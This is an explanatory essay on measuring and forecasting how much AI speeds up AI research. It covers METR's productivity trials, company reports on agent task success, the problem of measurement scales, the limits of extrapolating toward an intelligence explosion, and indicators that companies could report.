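The standard evidence against trusting people's impressions of how much AI speeds them up is METR's trial of experienced open-source developers, which used data from February to June 2025. METR took tasks from the developers' own projects and randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. The developers took about 20 per cent longer when they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

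The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so we can't infer anything about the present from the slowdown. But the developers' misjudgement is still relevant, because staff today might make the same mistake. Taking 20 per cent longer means working at 0.83 times the normal speed, and the developers thought they were working at about 1.2 times, so their estimate was about 1.4 times the true figure. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce the 12 reported at Anthropic to a little over 8. For misjudgement to explain the whole difference between 12 and Kwa's 2.5, the staff would have to be wrong by a factor of almost 5.

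Some of that difference may arise because people truthfully report how much faster they produce their current output, rather than how much faster their research advances. Suppose a researcher used to draw one important chart in a day. With AI, the researcher draws that chart and eleven others in the same time, each of which would have taken a day by hand. The researcher can truthfully report being 12 times as fast. But the other eleven charts were not worth a day's work, so the research may be only slightly better off. The example of experiments that people once skipped is similar, although a skipped experiment can turn out to be worth far more than a chart.

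Polls also have faults. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which had used a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR found that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse questions and a framing that could sway the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence. An emoji vote that colleagues can watch is even less careful, and the people most enthusiastic about AI may be the most likely to vote.

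METR started a new randomised trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the data were unreliable, mainly because more and more developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI. The developers who refuse are probably those who gain the most from it. For example, if AI made half the developers 1.2 times as fast and the other half 3 times as fast, the average would be 2.1, but the trial would find 1.2 if everyone in the second group refused.

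METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. Some developers now run several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long a task takes. A person who supervises three agents for an hour and records an hour for each task seems to have worked for three hours. In its February progress report, METR (2026) still judged that newer models make developers faster, probably by more than the raw data show.

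The trial therefore became harder to run as AI became more useful. At a company like Anthropic, a proper comparison would mean asking some researchers to work without AI for weeks, and the more AI helps them, the more work would be lost. Comparing different levels of AI help, such as this year's model and last year's, would lose less work and avoid most refusals. But it would measure only the difference between the two models, not the full uplift over working without AI.

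### Tasks that AI completes or leads

OpenAI has published the most detail on what its agents do. In September, *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported the company's claim that its agents did three days of work for every day of work by its human researchers.

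If a day of agent work were worth as much as a day of human work, this would mean a labour uplift of 4, and research would be twice as productive under Cotra's formula. A day of agent work is probably worth less, since people tend to keep the most important work for themselves. OpenAI warned that the overall pace of progress would probably rise more slowly than its measures of code, experiments and agent use, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

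OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) shows that the agents often fail. Of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, they completed an estimated 46 per cent without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

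Delegating a task to an AI agent saves little time until the agent succeeds fairly often, and then the speed-up grows quickly. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person has to redo every failure from the beginning. At a success rate of 23 per cent, the task takes an average of 2.8 hours of human time, barely less than doing it by hand. Doubling the success rate to 46 per cent reduces this only to 2.1 hours, which is 1.4 times as fast as working by hand. At 79 per cent, the task takes 1.1 hours, which is 2.7 times as fast.

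These figures are for well-chosen tasks of one length, and an agent's failed attempt may still save the researcher some time. The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers hand over. It will understate progress if they hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid the tasks on which agents fail.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, rather than how much it completes. It estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so it depends on whether they can correctly identify who led a piece of work.

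Even if the 26 per cent of work needed no human time, a fixed programme of research would be at most 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast by Amdahl's law, which is too little to explain a doubling. Most of the speed-up must come from AI helping with work that people still lead, or from projects that nobody would otherwise have started. Consistent with this, METR found in its interviews that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life" there.

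## Whether the factor can be known before such a system exists

The measurements so far come from companies where people still direct the research, and AI working alone can produce a very different result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, but their best efforts achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's gain.

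Although this test is narrow, covering only one training method, it suggests that a company can progress about twice as fast with AI's help while similar AI achieves little by itself. Anyone estimating the acceleration factor of a fully automated system must therefore extrapolate from a situation that differs in important ways.

### The choice of scale

People disagree about what intelligence is. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines it as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so a system that needed far more data to reach the same skill would count as less intelligent. Even if everyone agreed which of two systems was more intelligent, they would still have to decide by how much. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in rating points, but because ratings are logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. In a more extreme example,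 the same progress speeds up on a scale where capability grows as t^10 and slows down on one where it grows as 10 × log t.

The usual estimate of the acceleration factor compares recent progress with earlier progress. Suppose a capability index rises from 100 to 110 in one year and to 130 in the next.

| Scale | Gain in first year | Gain in second year | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the index | 0.095 | 0.167 | 1.75 |
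| The index itself | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| A scale that doubles every 10 points | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The ratio can depend on the scale used to measure capability because the baseline is usually past progress. That progress took place at lower levels of capability, which another scale may stretch differently. If an observer could compare progress with and without AI from the same starting point, a change of scale would stretch both rates equally and leave their ratio unchanged. This dependence on scale is a large part of why METR's alternative analyses of Anthropic's data ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

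### Scales that reach infinity on a narrow skill

Some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord gives the example of the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a machine runs on average before it goes wrong. Suppose an AI system makes four mistakes per 100 hours of work in one year, then three, two, one and none in the following years. Its mean time between failures is 25 hours, then 33, 50 and 100, and then it is infinite. The system has improved by only one mistake a year, yet these figures fit the growth equation with a p of 2, which would normally suggest an explosion.

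Ord compares this to a confusion in physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. Changing the coordinates does not remove the infinity at the centre.

METR's time horizon is partly a measure of this kind. Its tasks take people at most 16 hours, so the present version cannot measure very long horizons. Longer tasks would not fix the deeper problem, which is that an infinite horizon would show only that a system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might solve much harder problems with less compute. Ord also doubts that such a measure would go to infinity at the same time as the speed of research, because it measures how long a system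 can work without failing, not how quickly it works.

### Part of the curve and the whole of it

A forecaster with a perfect scale would still see only the part of the curve that AI has already climbed. Let f(A) be the speed of improvement when capability is A. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA ÷ f(A), and the time needed to go from today's capability, A₀, to infinity is the sum of all those small times:

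time to infinity = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if this sum is finite. The sum depends almost entirely on capability levels that no system has reached, so Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out an explosion unless we already know the form of f.

One of his examples is f(A) = A × log A. This could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each contributed in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they benefited slightly from one another's work. Capability then grows far faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity. Suppose a forecaster who doesn't know the true function fits the usual equation, dA/dt = k × A^p, to the curve at the start of each year. With natural logarithms and a starting capability of 100, the forecasts are as follows.

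| Years elapsed | Capability | Best-fitting p | Forecast wait until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.22 | 1 year |
| 1 | 270,000 | 1.08 | 1 year |
| 2 | 600 trillion | 1.03 | 1 year |

A forecaster could measure p correctly every time and still wrongly predict, each time, growth to infinity in exactly a year. A p below 1 today also would not rule out a later explosion, because returns could rise when AI took over the last tasks that people do.

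Rising growth rates are not decisive either. Ord imagines capability growing by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would grow about 310-fold in a year, but it would be finite on every date.

In the same example, local measurements are still useful for short-term forecasts. Half a year after the first forecast, the fitted equation predicts a capability of about 2,430, and the true figure is about 1,980. The equation wrongly predicts that capability will become infinite, but its forecast for the next six months is fairly good, and that may matter more to a company or government deciding what to do this year. Ord likewise treats a p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, though he would also want to know how p has been changing and how far the time per cycle can fall.

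### What happens when the researchers change

Even a short extrapolation assumes that whatever produced the trend stays in place. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that patterns in past economic data can break down when a government acts on them, because people change their behaviour in response. For example, unemployment had often been low when inflation was high. When governments accepted more inflation in the hope of more jobs, workers and companies came to expect the inflation, and the pattern weakened.

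Yudkowsky applies the Lucas critique to AI. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a graph that extended the historical trend in computing power until a $1,000 computer matched one human brain, then a thousand, and eventually a billion. The trend came from a period in which human brains did all the research. People have produced every technology in history with brains of essentially the same design, so the record contains no example of what happens when the researchers themselves improve.

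Suppose computers have always doubled in speed every two years. The underlying rule could be one doubling per two calendar years, or one doubling per two years of researchers' thinking. As long as researchers think at the same speed, both rules fit the data equally well, so collecting more of it would not help to choose between them. If AI researchers then think ten times as fast, the first rule still predicts a doubling in two years, while the second predicts one in about ten weeks.

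Choosing a historical parallel does not reveal the factor in advance. Yudkowsky notes that one person can compare self-improving AI to the invention of farming, another to the origin of life and a third to predicted upheavals that never came. Each comparison suggests a different curve, and how often a curve has occurred in history does not show whether AI will follow it.

He recommends modelling the causes instead, as Enrico Fermi did with his reactor. As Fermi's team withdrew a control rod in steps, the neutron count rose after each step and then levelled off. An observer with only the graph would have expected it to level off again. Before one more step, Fermi announced that this time the count would keep climbing, and it did. He had also calculated beforehand that the pile could sustain a reaction once it had between 56 and 57 layers of uranium. Fermi could predict behaviour that no reactor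 had yet shown because he understood what neutrons do inside uranium.

Nobody understands AI research well enough to know the factor before such a system exists. The research-growth equation is a start, since it separates the number of researchers from the difficulty of finding ideas, but its exponents are estimated from years when people did the research. They could change when AI does the research, for instance if copies of one model duplicate each other's work more than people do.

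The critique is strongest if the change is sudden. A gradual change gives forecasters some evidence about the new conditions while people are still involved. Claude already leads part of Anthropic's research, so recent trends partly reflect research done by AI. Uncertainty remains greatest for the tasks that AI takes over last, such as deciding which results to believe, because AI's work on them has contributed least to the trend so far.

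### How well extrapolation has done

Extrapolation has had some success despite these objections. Mowshowitz argues that METR's finding at Anthropic fits both already visible trends and what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying, and so changed earlier expectations only slightly. METR's own team, however, had not expected substantial acceleration. Cotra thinks a naive reading of the finding points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

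One success is weak evidence about full automation, because people were still directing the research. A result is also easier to call unsurprising after publication, so forecasts recorded beforehand are a better test.

Forecasts of the factor itself are rare and hard to score. Mowshowitz considers Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 for this year clearly too low because METR's central figure for Anthropic is about 2. But METR's figure also includes the effects of causes other than AI, and the evidence is consistent with an acceleration factor as low as 1.2. If Greenblatt was forecasting only AI's contribution, he may have been right.

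Cotra has a strong record over short periods. She came third of more than 400 people in AI Digest's 2025 forecasting survey, according to *It's Crunch Time*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Long-range forecasts are harder. Her 2020 report gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would transform the world by 2052. If superintelligence arrived within a year, as her latest extrapolation suggests, that date would be about 25 years too late.

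That extrapolation, which Cotra calls naive, starts from METR's doubling and assumes that better AI will keep making researchers faster. The result depends heavily on how quickly the speed-up compounds. In the table, the factor starts at 2 and doubles at various invented rates.

| How the factor changes | Factor after one year | Years of progress in that year, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
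| Doubles every year | 4 | 2.9 |
| Doubles every six months | 8 | 4.3 |
| Doubles every three months | 32 | 10.8 |

METR's measurement supplies the starting value but does not show which row is right. It compares the average pace over the past year with an earlier average, and a single change of pace can't show whether the pace is still rising. Published estimates rose during the autumn from at least 1.5 to 1.9, but the uncertainty in the latest figure is larger than that difference. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That supports the faster rows, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A reader would also need to know how many years of ordinary progress separate today's AI from superintelligence, which nobody has measured.

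The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has given figures for much later stages. In the *Takeoff Forecast* that accompanied its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland used a "progress multiplier", the acceleration factor for algorithms alone. They set it at 5 for an AI that surpasses the best human programmers, 25 for one that surpasses the best AI researchers, 250 for one that is far better still at AI research, and 2,000 for general superintelligence. They estimated how long people alone would take to get from each stage to the next, and used the multipliers to shorten that time. A step that would take people ten years takes two years at a multiplier of 5 and about five months at 25.

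The early part of *AI 2027* has held up well. The scenario had AI tripling the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027. METR's doubling of the overall pace of progress by October 2026 implies about the same tripling, if hardware and algorithms used to contribute equally. Mowshowitz therefore puts events several months ahead of the scenario. But the scenario's multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000 describe systems nobody has observed, so its accuracy about the multiplier of 3 is only weak support for them.

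Other forecasts also put full automation in the near future. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, some experts think it could happen within the next few years, based on benchmark trends and other evidence. Mowshowitz writes that METR's report led many people to shorten their timelines, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away, although the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. That extrapolation and Cotra's both rely on data from a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent.

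In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Here too, the result depends on the choice of curve. If Claude led 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, a straight line through those points reaches 90 per cent in November 2027, while a standard S-shaped curve reaches it by the end of January 2027. Both curves assume that AI will eventually be able to lead every kind of task, which is the point in dispute.

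### What companies could report

Better records would make some of these extrapolations more reliable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, based *When AI Builds AI* (2026) on a workshop it held. The report describes where experts disagree about how far automation could go, and what new evidence might help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators, some of which track whether people can still oversee the research, while others relate directly to its speed.

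The choice of scale would matter less if companies reported how much compute they needed each year to reach a fixed level of performance, because a halving of compute doesn't depend on how intelligence is measured. Chan and colleagues warn that this measure could miss a stall in the best achievable performance. The compute needed to score 50 per cent on a test could keep falling while the best achievable score stayed at 75 per cent. The figures would also not show whether AI, better data or larger training runs had caused the gain.

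**Narrow measures** would be less misleading alongside tests of other research skills. Most current tests concern software engineering, and Chan and colleagues want more that cover generating ideas and choosing between them. If the time horizon rose sharply while those scores barely moved, that would show that the time horizon no longer tracked research ability as a whole. New tests would also need to be hard, since the best models quickly reach full marks.

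Measuring the effect of replacing human researchers with AI requires experiments in which people alone, AI alone and mixed teams do the same research tasks. If AI alone caught up with the mixed teams, people would no longer be adding much, and the AI's results would directly show how automated researchers perform. These experiments are expensive because they need skilled people, and short tasks may not resemble real research.

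Companies could track signs of the change that are easier to measure. Software could record how researchers divide their time between doing the work and directing or checking AI, although employees may object to the monitoring. Finance departments could report what share of research spending goes on compute. For each major decision, such as starting a large training run, the people involved could record whether AI supplied the analysis, proposed the options or made a recommendation that they adopted unchanged. Companies could also list the actions that AI may take without human approval.

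The number of researchers is easy to report but could be a poor warning sign of full automation. As Chan and colleagues explain, people may become more valuable just before full automation, because the few tasks AI cannot do slow down everything else. A company might therefore keep hiring until shortly before it needed almost no researchers.

Ord proposes that leading companies report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because part of the curve is still unseen. If four successive cycles took 120, 60, 30 and 15 days and the halving continued, infinitely many cycles would fit into 240 days. Cycles of 120, 90, 75 and 70 days would suggest a minimum not far below 70 days. Four numbers cannot prove that a minimum exists, since a new method might shorten the cycle again. An engineer's account of why a training run takes 70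 days, and which steps have to happen in order, would be more informative than the numbers alone, just as Fermi's calculations were more informative than his graph.

AISI's primer also considers what evidence would help governments and the public keep track of AI research. It warns that AI could advance faster than anyone can measure its capabilities, assess the risks and test safeguards. People still set research priorities and judge results. A record of when AI starts to do this work would help with the change from human to AI researchers more than another benchmark score would, because it would show when the older data was no longer a reliable guide.

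Much of this information is commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide the most important case, in which one company has a much higher factor than the rest. If one company had a factor of 6 and four others had a factor of 1, the average would be 2. Reports would also have to become more frequent as research sped up.
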